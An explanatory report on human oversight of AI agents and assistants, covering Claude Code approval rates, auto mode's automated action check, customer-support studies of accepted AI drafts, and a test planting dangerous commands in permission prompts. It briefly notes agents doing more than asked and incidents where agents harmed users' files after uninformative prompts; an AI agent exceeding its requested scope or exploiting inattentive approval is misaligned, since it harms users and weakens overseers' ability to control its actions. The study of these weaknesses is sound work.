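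In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so people see far fewer prompts. Later approval rates will not be comparable with the 97%, because people will mostly be asked about actions that the check did not allow.

#### What changes with experience

New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures come from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.)

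Experienced users may have approved fewer actions in advance and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. But the rise in interruptions per turn doesn't show that they supervised each action more closely, because their turns may have contained more actions. In Anthropic's later study, an instruction led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by as much, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions among new users to 0.75 among experienced ones.

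Anthropic said the growth in automatic approval suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but added that the default settings required manual approval, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). People who dislike working with an agent may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users.

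Independent evidence suggests that fatigue plays a part. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were short of time. Some also said that agents did more than asked while staying within the permissions granted, so people who approve an action may not agree with the result.

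Developers often object to an AI agent's work only after seeing it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The second figure is approximate because an AI model classified the turns, but counting only interruptions would still miss most of the disagreement.

### Customer support

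Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support workers for a company that sells business software. An AI tool suggested replies while the workers chatted with customers. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar, so the count may include replies that workers would have written anyway. By this definition, workers followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly figures ran from 23% to 50%. These figures come from the November 2024 manuscript of an article published in 2025.

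Access to the tool raised problems resolved per hour by 15% on average, and workers who followed more of its suggestions gained more. The gain was about 10% for the fifth of workers who had followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and close to 25% for the fifth who had followed the most. Following the suggestions may have caused the difference, or some workers may have followed more of them because the tool suited them better.

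Technical faults provide some evidence that workers learned from the suggestions. When the tool stopped working, workers who had followed it closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had often ignored it did not. Faults were rare, though, and the chats during them may have been unusual.

Workers followed more suggestions over time, and most of the rise was among those who had followed the fewest at first. The third with the lowest initial adherence started below 20%, but their rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. The third with the highest initial adherence stayed just above 50%. Workers with more than a year's experience initially followed 30% of suggestions and those with less than three months followed 37%, but the two groups had converged five months later. The researchers found the same pattern when they tracked individuals,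 so the rise was not only due to low-adherence workers leaving.

The most skilled workers increased their adherence to the tool's suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though the tool slightly reduced their resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may not take the time to write a better reply when an adequate one is already on the screen.

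#### Drafts sent unedited

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, recorded whether customer service workers at Alibaba edited an AI's text before sending it. The experiment included 5,940 fairly new workers who handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, a random half of them had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution near the start of each chat. Those workers could send a draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

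| What workers did with the AI's text | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 17.1% |
| Edited it, then sent it | 4.4% |
| Did not use it | 78.5% |

When workers used the AI's text, they sent it unedited about four times in five. Use grew over the four weeks, mainly because workers sent more drafts unedited. Some workers (17.9%) never used the assistant, and others (6.2%) used it in every chat.

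The overall rate again depends on how it is averaged. Workers used the assistant in 21.5% of chats, but the average of their daily rates was 28.7%. The daily average is higher because workers used the assistant in a larger share of chats on days when they handled fewer. If one worker uses it in 10 of 100 chats and another in 10 of 20, the rate is 17% across all chats but 30% averaged across the two workers.

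Access to the assistant sped up chats slightly and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on whether customers came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant could improve the wording of a reply, but company rules determined which solutions a worker could offer.

The workers with the lowest earlier ratings used the assistant most, in 39.3% of chats, and their ratings improved the most. The top-rated fifth used it in 18.3% of chats, and their ratings fell. The researchers had sorted workers by their ratings in the previous four weeks, so some of this may be regression to the mean, if the comparison with the control group did not fully correct for it. But slightly more of the top-rated group's customers also came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers divided their attention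 between several chats at once, and found no sign that these workers trusted it too much.

### Do people accept bad suggestions less often?

Acceptance is a sign of quality only if people use good suggestions more often than bad ones. Ni and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing the problem named in the AI's suggestion with the one the worker recorded at the end of the chat.

| Workers, by earlier rating | Used the suggestion when the problems matched | Used it when they did not match |
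|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Top-rated fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 suggestions name the wrong problem. At the lowest-rated group's rates, workers would use 323 right suggestions and 74 wrong ones. Wrong suggestions would make up 18.6% of those they used, only slightly less than the 20% of those they saw. At the top-rated group's rates, the share would be 16.4%. The top-rated workers used far fewer suggestions overall but were hardly better at telling which ones to use.

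The match is an imperfect measure of quality. A worker who accepts a wrong diagnosis may then record it as the customer's problem, so the mistake would count as a match and make workers look more selective than they were. But a suggestion that names the wrong problem may still contain a useful reply, so using it is not always an error. Workers took about six to eight seconds on average to adopt or reject a suggestion.

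Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which access to GPT-4 improved management consultants' answers on some tasks but could make them worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. This suggests that the consultants sometimes accepted wrong answers, because recognising and rejecting them would have taken time but should not have made the consultants' own answers worse.

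#### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

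The drop within sessions suggests that the number of prompts is part of the problem. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode. Its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the comparison is incomplete without the rate of false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

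This weakness would not show up in an ordinary approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, users who catch every dangerous request will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who catch none.

People may also approve a bad action because the prompt gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the times it caused no trouble.

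#### More code kept, more security flaws

Developers do not necessarily keep the safer code. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the code agents produced survived when agents wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both wrote some of it. Yet according to an automated scanner, the sessions where agents wrote virtually all of the code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as the mixed sessions, and about 3.8 times as many as code people wrote themselves.

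Developers who let an agent write all their code may check it less, which would explain both results. They may also be building different things, such as quick prototypes where security matters less. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both kinds of developer similar tasks and examine the code the developers rejected as well as the code they kept.
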